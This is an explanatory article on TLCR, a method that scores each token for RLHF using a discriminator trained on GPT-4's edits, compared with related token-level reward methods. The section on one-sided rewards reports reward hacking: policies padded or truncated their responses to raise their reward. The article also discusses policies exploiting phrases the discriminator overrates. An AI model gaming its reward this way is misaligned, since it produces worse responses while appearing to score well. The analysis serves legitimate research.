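# TLCR: token-level continuous rewards from a discriminator in reinforcement learning from human feedback

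## Rewards for whole responses and rewards for single tokens

Eunseop Yoon and colleagues introduced TLCR (Token-Level Continuous Reward) in a 2024 paper in the Findings of ACL. The method changes the rewards used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making a language model's responses more like the ones people prefer. Ordinary RLHF gives the model one score for each response. TLCR gives a separate reward between -1 and 1 for every token, the word or piece of a word that the model generates at each step. The rewards come from a classifier trained on GPT-4's corrections of poor responses.

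### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they pick. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for this process, used about 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 edition).

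The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $R_\phi$ for the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{R_\phi(x,y_c)}}{e^{R_\phi(x,y_c)} + e^{R_\phi(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_c) - R_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

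where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(R_\phi(x,y_c) - R_\phi(x,y_r))$ over all the comparisons, the standard loss in Lambert's chapter on reward models. Only the difference between two complete responses enters this loss. If an annotator rejected a response because of one bad phrase, the label doesn't record which phrase it was.

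In the last stage the language model goes by the name of policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing the next token. The goal is a high score without too much drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their token probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy can learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but no person would prefer.

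### Generation as a series of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, one has to describe writing as a series of decisions. At step $t$ the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Nothing random happens in between: the token joins the text, and the longer text is the next state. Each action earns a reward $r_t$. Under a sequence-level reward, the ordinary kind in RLHF, nearly all of these rewards are zero:

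$$r_T = R_\phi(x,y), \qquad r_t = 0 \;\text{ for every } t < T,$$

with $T$ the position of the last token. Many implementations also subtract the KL penalty token by token, so the intermediate rewards are not exactly zero in practice. But that part depends only on the distance from the starting model, and carries no information about whether a word was a good choice.

The algorithm that TLCR uses, and that made RLHF popular, is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It doesn't act on the rewards directly. It first looks at the return, the sum of the rewards from a given token onwards:

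$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set it to 1. With a sequence-level reward, then, the return at every position is simply the final score. PPO also trains an extra network to estimate the value $V(s_t)$, the return that the policy can expect on average from the text so far. Comparing the estimates before and after a token gives that token's advantage:

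$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive advantage means that the token left the response in better shape than the policy's average choice at that point would have, and a negative one means the opposite. PPO raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[m_t A_t\big], \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{when } A_t \ge 0 \\ \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{when } A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

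The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Once the ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ (often 0.2) from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token's term in the objective becomes constant and stops contributing to the gradient. This limits how much any one batch of responses can change the policy.

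### One wrong name

Yoon and colleagues give the example of a question about who runs the confectionery company Mars, answered with "The Chief Executive Officer is Elon Musk." The sentence is grammatical and addresses the question, and only the name is wrong.

As a made-up example, suppose the reward model scores this response at -2, while the policy's answers to the prompt average +1. Suppose also that each word is one token, there is no KL penalty, and PPO has a perfect value network. The last column of the table uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual choice with PPO. GAE adds the advantages of later tokens to each token's own advantage, shrinking them by a factor $\lambda$, commonly 0.95, for every step of distance.

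| Token | Reward | Return | Value before the token | One-step advantage | GAE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -2.32 |
| Chief | 0 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -2.44 |
| Executive | 0 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -2.57 |
| Officer | 0 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -2.71 |
| is | 0 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -2.85 |
| Elon | 0 | -2 | 1 | -3 | -3.00 |
| Musk | 0 | -2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| . | -2 | -2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |

The return is the same in every row, so it can't show where the mistake is. The one-step advantage can, because the expected score drops from 1 to -2 at "Elon" and nowhere else; by "Musk", it already reflects the mistake. So a sequence-level reward doesn't rule out token-level learning, provided that the value estimates are good. But even with perfect estimates, training with GAE lowers the probability of the five correct words before the name almost as much as that of the name itself. This averages out over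 many responses, because the same opening words also come before correct names and are then pushed up, but in any single response it is noise.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens made a response good or bad. It is harder for a real value network than the table suggests, because the network has to learn from the same final scores that it is supposed to trace back to particular tokens. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that the quality of the network's estimates is still debated. Some newer algorithms don't use these estimates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is popular for training models to reason, compares several responses to one prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the answer about Mars, "The" would then get the same penalty as "Elon".

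Giving every token the same advantage has worked better than it sounds. Zhang calls it a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses, and Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, points out that methods without a value network are already competitive. The case for token-level rewards is therefore that sequence-level rewards discard information, not that they fail. With sequence-level rewards, the policy may need many more responses to learn what it could have learned directly from a correction of one word.

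Sequence-level rewards also remain the norm. In the 2026 edition, Lambert writes that most RLHF uses them, as does most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no reward model is necessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes their appeal to simplicity and scale, but lists token-level credit assignment as an active research problem. Responses have also grown longer. Zhang puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens, and the average response from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 23,000 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The survey counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit more finely.

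### Fixed rewards for edited tokens

Rewarding individual tokens requires token-level judgments, but preference datasets contain only judgments of whole responses. Asking people to mark every word would be slow and expensive. In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced FIGA, a method that has a stronger language model correct poor responses and derives token-level judgments from the changes.

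Guo and colleagues began with prompts that came with a good reference response, and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write its own. A reward model scored both. To focus the training data on clear failures, they kept a prompt only if Alpaca's response scored below one threshold, the reference scored above another, and the gap between the two scores was large enough. ChatGPT then classified each failure as too little detail, inaccuracy, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or off-topic content. It also revised the response using the reference, changing as little as possible.

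The small changes keep the revised response close to the way the model already writes, so training on it moves the model less from its starting point than training on the reference would. They also make the comparison informative, whereas two independently written answers can differ in almost every word, mostly in ways unrelated to quality.

To find the changed tokens, Guo and colleagues computed the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one token sequence into the other. If a reviser changed "Elon Musk" to "Grant Reid" in the answer about Mars, the distance would be two substitutions, and the other words would match. Each token then gets a weight according to what happened to it. Write $\hat{y}$ for the original response and $\tilde{y}$ for the revised one:

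$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \tilde{y}_t \text{ is new or a substitute} \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{r}_t = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if the revision removed or replaced } \hat{y}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The letters are those of Guo and colleagues, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have no connection here with the KL penalty or the discount factor. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and $\gamma$ is zero or more. The loss is

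$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde{r}_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, x) \;+\; \sum_t \hat{r}_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x).$$

Minimising the first sum raises the probability of the tokens in the revised response, with weight $\alpha$ on the reviser's new words and $\gamma$ on the rest. Minimising the second sum lowers the probability of the words the reviser removed. After "The Chief Executive Officer is", the model becomes more likely to continue with "Grant" and less likely to continue with "Elon". Words the reviser kept get no penalty, unlike "The" in the GAE column above.

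This is weighted fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Without the second sum, and with every token of the reference response given the same weight, it would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues compare their weights to a simplified version of PPO's advantage, and both do scale how strongly training changes each token's log-probability. But PPO trains on responses the current policy has just written, while FIGA trains on a fixed set of stored ones, so if the policy starts making new kinds of mistakes during training, the dataset has no labels for them. However, FIGA needs no value network and no sampling during training, and in Guo and colleagues' own tests it beat PPO by 1.8 points and the model it started from by 3.2.

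These token-level labels can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DRLC, which Meng Cao and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a language model mark the good and bad segments of a response and uses the marks as rewards. Yoon and colleagues give a general form for discrete token-level rewards, in which a good token gets +1, a bad token −1, and a neutral token 0.

With this, the policy no longer has to learn from one final number where a response went wrong, but the scheme doesn't measure how wrong each token is. FIGA has the same limitation, because tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changes the weight of all new words or all removed words at once and can't separate one mistake from another. Yoon and colleagues set out to fix this, arguing that a few predefined values cannot reflect how much people would prefer or dislike a token in its context. One of their examples is an answer that spells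 "samosa" as "samoosa", which a fixed scheme would penalize exactly as much as naming Elon Musk the head of Mars.

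## How the token-level discriminator is trained

TLCR's discriminator is a classifier that estimates how likely people are to prefer each token. Yoon and colleagues used a dataset meant for making models more helpful and less harmful, with about 112,000 prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. They set aside 40% of it, about 45,000 comparisons, for the discriminator and had GPT-4 add the token-level detail that the comparisons lack.

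### Labels from GPT-4's edits

For each comparison, GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) received the prompt, the rejected response and the chosen one. It was instructed to compare the two responses, reason about why people preferred the chosen one, and then revise the rejected one with as few changes as possible.

Yoon and colleagues included the chosen response because people's preferences are hard to define in an instruction. The chosen response gives GPT-4 some evidence of what the annotators wanted in this case. If they preferred a shorter answer or a refusal, for example, GPT-4 can edit in that direction instead of relying on its own idea of a good response.

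Comparing the chosen and rejected responses directly would be less informative because they are written independently. The paper's other sample answer about Mars begins "Since 2008, it has been Grant F. Reid." That sentence shares no words with the one about Elon Musk, so a direct comparison would mark "Chief Executive Officer" as just as bad as the wrong name.

The labels therefore come from the edit distance between the rejected response and GPT-4's revision, a technique that FIGA had already used. The standard algorithm builds up the distance from shorter pieces of text. Let $d(i,j)$ be the smallest number of edits that turns the first $i$ tokens of the rejected response into the first $j$ tokens of the revised one. Then

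$$d(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} d(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a token)} \\ d(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(add a token)} \\ d(i-1,\,j-1) + c_{ij} & \text{(keep or substitute a token),} \end{cases}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. Tracing back the choices that led to the final value gives the edits themselves. A token in the rejected response is negative if GPT-4 deleted or replaced it. A token in the revised response is positive if GPT-4 added it or put it in place of another. All other tokens are neutral.

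As a made-up example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the rejected response is "Honestly , Sydney is the capital ." and GPT-4 changes it to "Canberra is the capital city ." Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the comparison looks like this:

| Rejected response | Label | Edit | Revised response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | negative | deletion | | |
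| , | negative | deletion | | |
| Sydney | negative | substitution | Canberra | positive |
| is | neutral | none | is | neutral |
| the | neutral | none | the | neutral |
| capital | neutral | none | capital | neutral |
| | | addition | city | positive |
| . | neutral | none | . | neutral |

The four edits give three negative tokens and two positive ones. The algorithm could also have replaced "Honestly" with "Canberra" and deleted "Sydney", which would take the same number of edits and give the same labels. Other ties can change the labels. If GPT-4 shortens "very very good" to "very good", the algorithm can count either "very" as the deleted one, although the error only appears at the second.

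The labels also don't distinguish padding from false information, so "Honestly" and "Sydney" are both negative. If a rejected response leaves out something important, it has no token to label negative for the omission. Only the positive labels on the tokens GPT-4 adds reflect what was missing.

GPT-4 can be wrong, and *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists TLCR among the methods that rely heavily on noisy labels from language models. One way to reduce the noise is to label everything several times. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced TokenHD, a system for finding false statements in which an AI critic assesses each output repeatedly, so that less depends on any one critique. Yoon and colleagues describe only one revision per response for TLCR.

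### The loss and what it estimates

The discriminator starts out as Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Write $D_t$ for its estimate of the probability that token $a_t$ is positive, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -p_t \log D_t - (1-p_t)\log(1-D_t), \qquad p_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{positive} \\ 0.5 & \text{neutral} \\ 0 & \text{negative.} \end{cases}$$

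For "Canberra" only the first term remains, so the loss is 0.11 if the discriminator outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. For "Sydney" these losses are swapped. For a neutral token such as "is", either output gives a loss of 1.20, and the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the output is 0.5. Neutral tokens make up most of the text when edits are small, and without a target for them, nothing in training would keep their scores near 0.5.

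Yoon and colleagues don't work out what number this training aims for, but it follows from the loss. Take all the cases in which the same token follows the same text, and let $P_+$, $P_-$ and $P_0$ be the shares in which its label is positive, negative and neutral. The average loss is

$$-\left(P_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0\right)\log D - \left(P_- + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0\right)\log(1-D).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

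$$\frac{P_+ + \frac{1}{2}P_0}{D} = \frac{P_- + \frac{1}{2}P_0}{1-D},$$

and because the two numerators add up to 1, the minimum is at

$$D = P_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0.$$

If GPT-4 removes a token 30% of the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, the discriminator's ideal output is 0.35. The ideal output is 0.5 both for a token that GPT-4 never changes and for one that it adds as often as it removes.

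The discriminator therefore learns to estimate how consistently GPT-4 edits a token in one direction, not how much the token matters. A misspelling and a false name both have an ideal score of 0 if GPT-4 always corrects them, which is awkward for a method meant to tell such mistakes apart. Serious mistakes may still get lower scores on average if GPT-4 corrects them more reliably than small ones, but the labels don't guarantee this. In practice, a long stretch of text almost never occurs twice in the data, so the shares are averages over passages that the network treats as similar.

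GPT-4 also has more information than the discriminator. It is given the whole rejected response and the chosen one when it edits, while the discriminator scores each token using only the prompt and the text up to that point. If an answer says "two reasons" and then gives three, GPT-4 may change "two" to "three", but the discriminator can't detect a mistake at "two" because the reasons come later. The discriminator also has no chosen response to check facts against, so to recognise that Sydney is wrong it has to rely on what Llama-2 learned in pretraining or on similar questions in its own training data. But because it doesn't need a chosen response, it can score any response to any prompt, including the new responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning.

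Yoon and colleagues trained the discriminator for two passes over the data, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a limit of 512 tokens for the prompt and response combined.

### Accuracy and examples

The discriminator predicted the token labels with 81.4% accuracy on test data labelled in the same way. Because the labels came from GPT-4, this figure measures agreement with GPT-4's edits, though Yoon and colleagues take it as confirmation that the discriminator matches human preferences at the token level. They didn't use human labels because, they argue, people would find it hard to judge text in such small units.

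People can also check token rewards in a rougher way. *RED* (2024), which introduces a way of spreading the reward for a whole response over its tokens, reports a study in which 20 people each answered ten questions about whether the resulting rewards were reasonable overall and highlighted the most important tokens. They approved of 97% of the reward sequences, though such a study can't show whether every token's score is right.

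The 81.4% accuracy is also hard to interpret because Yoon and colleagues don't report how common each label is or the accuracy for each one. In the Canberra example, 8 of the 13 tokens are neutral, so labeling every token neutral would be 62% accurate. If GPT-4 replaces five tokens in a 100-token response, the same rule would be 95% accurate. But if the test left out neutral tokens, guessing might be right only about half the time, and 81.4% would be a good result.

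In the paper's examples, the discriminator scores "Elon Musk" negatively in the answers about Mars. In the answer that names Grant Reid, it gives a negative score to the "08" of "2008", because the date is wrong, and positive scores to the correct details that follow. In two answers about samosas, it scores "samoosa" negatively and "samosa" positively, although "samoosa" is a common spelling in South Africa.

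The third example is a request for the first ten prime numbers. One answer gives the correct list once, and the other gives it four times in a row. The discriminator scores the first list positively in both answers and the repetitions negatively. The repetitions contain the same tokens as the first list, so the scores can't depend on the tokens alone.

The positive scores are a little surprising. If GPT-4 left a correct list of primes unchanged, the list's tokens would be neutral and should score near 0.5. Presumably GPT-4 added correct details to enough other responses that the discriminator learned to score correct details as positive in general. That would be useful, but these few selected examples don't show how often the discriminator gets such cases wrong.

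### Quality or authorship

GPT-4 wrote every positive token in the training data and none of the negative ones. The discriminator could therefore lower its loss partly by learning which words GPT-4 tends to use, whether or not they are better, and this may also explain its accuracy. The training data does little to separate GPT-4's preferences from quality. At the first substitution in a response, for example, the discriminator receives the same preceding text twice, once followed by the original token and once by GPT-4's choice.

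Research on detecting AI-edited text suggests that this kind of signal exists. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a model trained on very similar labels, made by aligning texts with their AI-edited versions and marking which words changed. The model accurately finds AI-edited words from the edited text alone. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) is some evidence against a simple GPT-4 style that the discriminator could pick up, but classifiers in that paper still distinguished AI-edited from human-written texts with 69.8% to 93.1% accuracy, depending on the classifier. Neither paper tests TLCR's discriminator, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that the discriminator uses authorship as a shortcut.

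Ordinary reward models have a related weakness. *ReMoDetect* (2024) reports that they score text from models trained on human preferences above human-written text, which makes them a useful starting point for AI-text detectors. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) observes that reward models trained on preference pairs often exploit superficial cues. It measures this by rewording a response without changing its meaning and checking how much the reward model's preference shifts.

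A similar test would work for TLCR: ask GPT-4 to put mistakes into good responses, and see whether the discriminator gives those mistakes high scores. The T-REG method of Zhou and colleagues largely removes the problem by using the same language model for both sides of the comparison. It prompts the model to rewrite a response, once to improve it and once to make it worse, and scores each token by how much more probable it is under the first prompt than under the second. Habits of wording that don't depend on the prompt cancel out. T-REG also relies on these scores less than TLCR relies on its own, using them only to supplement training on whole-response preferences.

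Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their discriminator "exhibits a bias due to the ambiguity of good human preference", but they don't say what it is biased towards.

### Token scores from a rewriting model

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes RLMEC, a method for questions with known answers. RLMEC also turns edits into scores, but its reward model is a reviser instead of a classifier. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, first demonstrates the task on wrong solutions by finding the first faulty step and correcting the solution from there with minimal edits. A smaller model learns to do the same.

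RLMEC scores a new solution using the probability of each token under the rewriting model, which is high for tokens the model would keep and low for tokens it would replace. The reward is this probability minus 0.5, limited to between -0.1 and 0 in wrong solutions and between 0 and 0.5 in correct ones. Like TLCR's rewards, these are continuous, but whether they can be positive or negative depends on whether the whole solution is correct.

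The rewriter's input includes both the full solution and a reference solution, so it can recognise a mistake that only becomes clear later. This is an advantage over TLCR's discriminator, but the rewriter needs a reference solution for every training question, which open-ended conversations don't have.

RLMEC also depends on a second loss, which trains the policy to imitate the corrected solutions. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed this loss, their 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 58.2% to 7.4%. When they removed only the token-level supervision, accuracy was 58.4%. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, token-level supervision added 0.7 points. Most of the benefit evidently came from imitating the corrections. Yoon and colleagues criticise RLMEC for this dependence on regularisation and attribute it to an inadequate reward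 model.

### Token scores without token labels

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, do without edits altogether. Their model, Q-RM, gives each token a score $Z$, and its training data consists only of chosen and rejected responses. It fits the average scores to the preferences with a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar{Z}(y_c) - \bar{Z}(y_r)] - c\big),$$

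where $\bar{Z}$ is the average over a response's tokens, and $\beta$ and $c$ are constants, set to 0.2 and 2. Nothing in the formula says which token deserves the blame for a rejected response. But if tokens like "Sydney" turn up after questions like this one mostly in rejected responses, lowering their scores is an effective way to fit the data. No reviser is involved, so GPT-4's habits can't enter through the labels.

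The scores also have a different meaning. Assuming that the best policy is almost deterministic, Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that differences between the scores of possible next tokens match differences in their Q-values. A token's Q-value is the return that the best policy could still achieve after choosing it. TLCR's labels record only whether GPT-4 changed the token.

With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy, PPO with Q-RM solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems on the first try, against 66.3% with a sequence-level reward model. The comparison didn't include TLCR. A further test on the same problems is more relevant to TLCR's 81.4%. The sequence-level reward model and a token-level model derived from DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model) were both better than Q-RM at recognising which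 of two responses was correct, yet both produced worse policies. The test covers one dataset and measures accuracy on pairs of responses instead of single tokens, but it is a reason not to assume that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy.

### Whether a single token can be scored

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a single token often carries too little meaning for a score to make sense. It scores sentences instead, again using only preferences between whole responses. The paper lists TLCR among the methods that use advanced AI systems to label individual tokens.

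TLCR's discriminator scores each token in the context of the prompt and all the preceding text, and it can give a token that makes no difference a score near 0.5. Other tokens can decide the meaning of a whole statement. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a paper on repairing computer code, gives the example of changing `a = b` to `a = c`, which replaces only one of three tokens but completely changes what the line does. The paper argues for measuring edits by the line, because counting tokens makes this change look small. TLCR uses edits to locate changes, not to measure how serious they are, and in this example it would label exactly the right token.

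The objection is stronger when GPT-4 rewrites a whole clause. Every new token, including articles and commas, then gets the same positive label, while words that happen to appear in both versions stay neutral. GPT-4 improved the clause as a whole, so the labels on individual words depend partly on how the two versions happen to align.

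## How the discriminator's confidence becomes a reward in PPO

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses, and the discriminator, whose weights no longer change, scores every token. Yoon and colleagues turn each score $D_t$ into a reward with

$$r_t = 2D_t - 1,$$

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into the range from -1 to 1. A token with a score of 0.9 earns 0.8, a token with 0.5 earns nothing, and a token with 0.1 costs 0.8.

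### An average of discrete rewards

The discriminator's loss is lowest at $D_t = P_+ + \frac{1}{2}P_0$, where $P_+$, $P_0$ and $P_-$ are the shares of cases in which GPT-4's edits make the token positive, neutral and negative. The three shares add up to 1, so an ideal discriminator gives the reward

$$r_t = 2P_+ + P_0 - (P_+ + P_0 + P_-) = P_+ - P_-.$$

This is the average label if positive, neutral and negative labels count as +1, 0 and -1, so TLCR's continuous reward is ideally the expected value of the discrete reward. This follows from Yoon and colleagues' loss, though they don't mention it.

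An average can hide very different cases:

| Positive | Neutral | Negative | Ideal score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 65% | 0% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.3 |

This ambiguity may do little harm in PPO, which optimizes the expected return. Replacing a random reward with its average leaves the expected return the same and removes some noise. The ambiguity matters more when GPT-4's edits vary for a reason the discriminator can't detect, such as something later in the response.

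A token with a reward of 0 can still change the policy, because PPO's update depends on the advantage. If the policy's usual choices at some point earn 0.3, a token that earns 0 there and leads to equally good continuations has a negative advantage, and PPO makes it less likely. So Yoon and colleagues aren't quite right to interpret a reward of 0 as a sign that the policy has no immediate need to change.

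Because the formula uses the discriminator's exact probability, a token can be classified correctly and still get the wrong reward. If the right probability for a token is 0.7 and the discriminator outputs 0.99, the classification is correct, but the reward is 0.98 instead of 0.4. The 81.4% accuracy doesn't measure errors of this kind, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls.

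### Rounding the rewards

To test whether the continuous scale helps, Yoon and colleagues also trained a variant called TLCR-fixed, which rounds the discriminator's output to +1, 0 or -1. It treats a token as neutral if both class probabilities, $D_t$ and $1-D_t$, are below 0.6.

| Discriminator's score | TLCR | TLCR-fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | -0.90 | -1 |
| 0.38 | -0.24 | -1 |
| 0.42 | -0.16 | 0 |
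| 0.58 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.24 | +1 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | +1 |

When the discriminator's score rises from 0.58 to 0.62, TLCR's continuous reward increases by 0.08, while the rounded reward in TLCR-fixed jumps from 0 to 1. Rounding can also exaggerate weak evidence. If GPT-4 adds a token in a quarter of cases and leaves it unchanged in the rest, the ideal score is 0.625. TLCR then gives the token a reward of 0.25, which is the average label, and TLCR-fixed gives it 1.

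The two variants' rewards differ in size as well as resolution. Just outside the neutral band, TLCR-fixed's rewards are about five times as large as TLCR's, so a KL penalty of the same strength restrains the policy less there. The paper lists only one KL coefficient, so some of the variants' difference in performance could come from the scale of the rewards.

### Returns and advantages

Ordinary RLHF often treats a whole response as one action with one score. Yoon and colleagues instead follow the original form of PPO, in which every action has its own reward. In a made-up example with undiscounted returns, the four tokens of a response earn 0.2, 0.9, -0.8 and 0.1. Their total is 0.4, the same as if the response had received a single final score of 0.4.

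| Token | Token reward | Return | Value before the token | Return with a single score | Value with a single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | -0.8 | -0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With token rewards, the return is lowest at the third token, where the mistake is. The second token has the highest reward but a return of only 0.2, because its return includes the mistake that follows.

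The two value columns assume a perfect value network and a policy whose average reward is 0.1 per token, regardless of the preceding tokens. The one-step advantages are then 0.1, 0.8, -0.9 and 0 in both schemes. With a perfect value network, PPO therefore gets no more information from token rewards than from the single score.

Token rewards make the value network much easier to train. With a single score, the network has to learn that the expected result rises to 1.3 after the second token and falls back to 0.4 after the third. With token rewards, it only has to learn to predict 0.1 for each remaining token. The difference can be large early in training. If the network outputs 0 everywhere, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the third token an advantage of -0.71 with token rewards and +0.38 with the single score, so the single score would make the policy more likely to repeat the mistaken third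 token.

### PPO settings

For this stage, Yoon and colleagues used 40% of the dataset, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, one pass over the data and a KL coefficient of 0.1. They trained with DeepSpeed-Chat, a software framework for RLHF. The paper doesn't give the discount factor $\gamma$ or GAE's $\lambda$, which together control how much later tokens affect the credit given to earlier ones. The formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* multiplies a later token's contribution by $\gamma\lambda$ for each step of distance.

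The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.95. Lambert explains that RLHF usually uses a discount factor of 1 because the aim is to improve the completion as a whole, not individual tokens. That reasoning applies less clearly to TLCR. With a single score at the end of a 300-token response, a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the first token's return to 5% of the score. With token rewards, every token would still get its own reward in full, and the discount factor would determine how much the rewards of later tokens count toward its return.

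The KL coefficient is also hard to compare across the two kinds of reward. Suppose the implementation subtracts the penalty token by token, as many do. A token's total reward is then

$$r_t - 0.1 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A discriminator reward of 0.2 cancels the penalty for making a token about seven times as likely as in the starting model. A sequence-level score of 4, spread over 200 tokens, comes to 0.02 per token, which cancels the penalty for increasing a token's probability by only about 22%. The same penalty coefficient can therefore constrain the model much less in TLCR than with a sequence-level reward.

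### Length and one-sided rewards

PPO adds up the token rewards, so a response's total reward depends on its length. If the rewards average 0.1 per token, a 100-token response totals 10 and a 200-token response totals 20. Without discounting, the policy gains by writing more whenever the expected reward from the additional tokens exceeds their KL penalty. A sequence-level score doesn't automatically grow with length, although a reward model can learn to favour long answers.

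The discriminator offers some protection against padding because it can give it a negative score, as it did with the repeated lists of prime numbers. To test what happens without this protection, Yoon and colleagues trained one policy using only the rewards of 0 or more and another using only the rewards of 0 or less. During training they tracked response length, KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

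Removing the negative rewards made the responses longer, and removing the positive rewards made them shorter. In both cases, the KL divergence and the perplexity rose sharply. Yoon and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without producing better responses.

Both outcomes follow from adding up the token rewards. If no token's reward can be negative, adding a token never lowers the total. When no reward can be positive, the total is at most 0, and a policy can get close to that by ending its response almost immediately. The KL penalty should have discouraged such large changes, but evidently it wasn't strong enough.

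The experiment is good evidence that TLCR needs both positive and negative rewards. It is weaker evidence that having both prevents reward hacking, because removing half of the scale creates a much stronger incentive to hack the reward than the full method does. A smaller bias could still add up. If the discriminator overrates ordinary text by 0.05 per token, 200 unnecessary tokens add 10 points, as much as ten perfect tokens. Two useful checks, which Yoon and colleagues don't report, would be to reward the average per token instead of the total and to compare the quality of responses of equal length.

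The policy could also learn to use phrases that the discriminator overrates, without changing the length of its responses. The discriminator learned from a fixed set of responses, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's responses may differ from this set as training continues. They suggest updating the discriminator along with the policy but leave this to future work.

### Dividing an existing score

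Other methods keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score among the tokens. This can make learning easier without changing which response is best, as long as each response's token rewards still add up to its original score.

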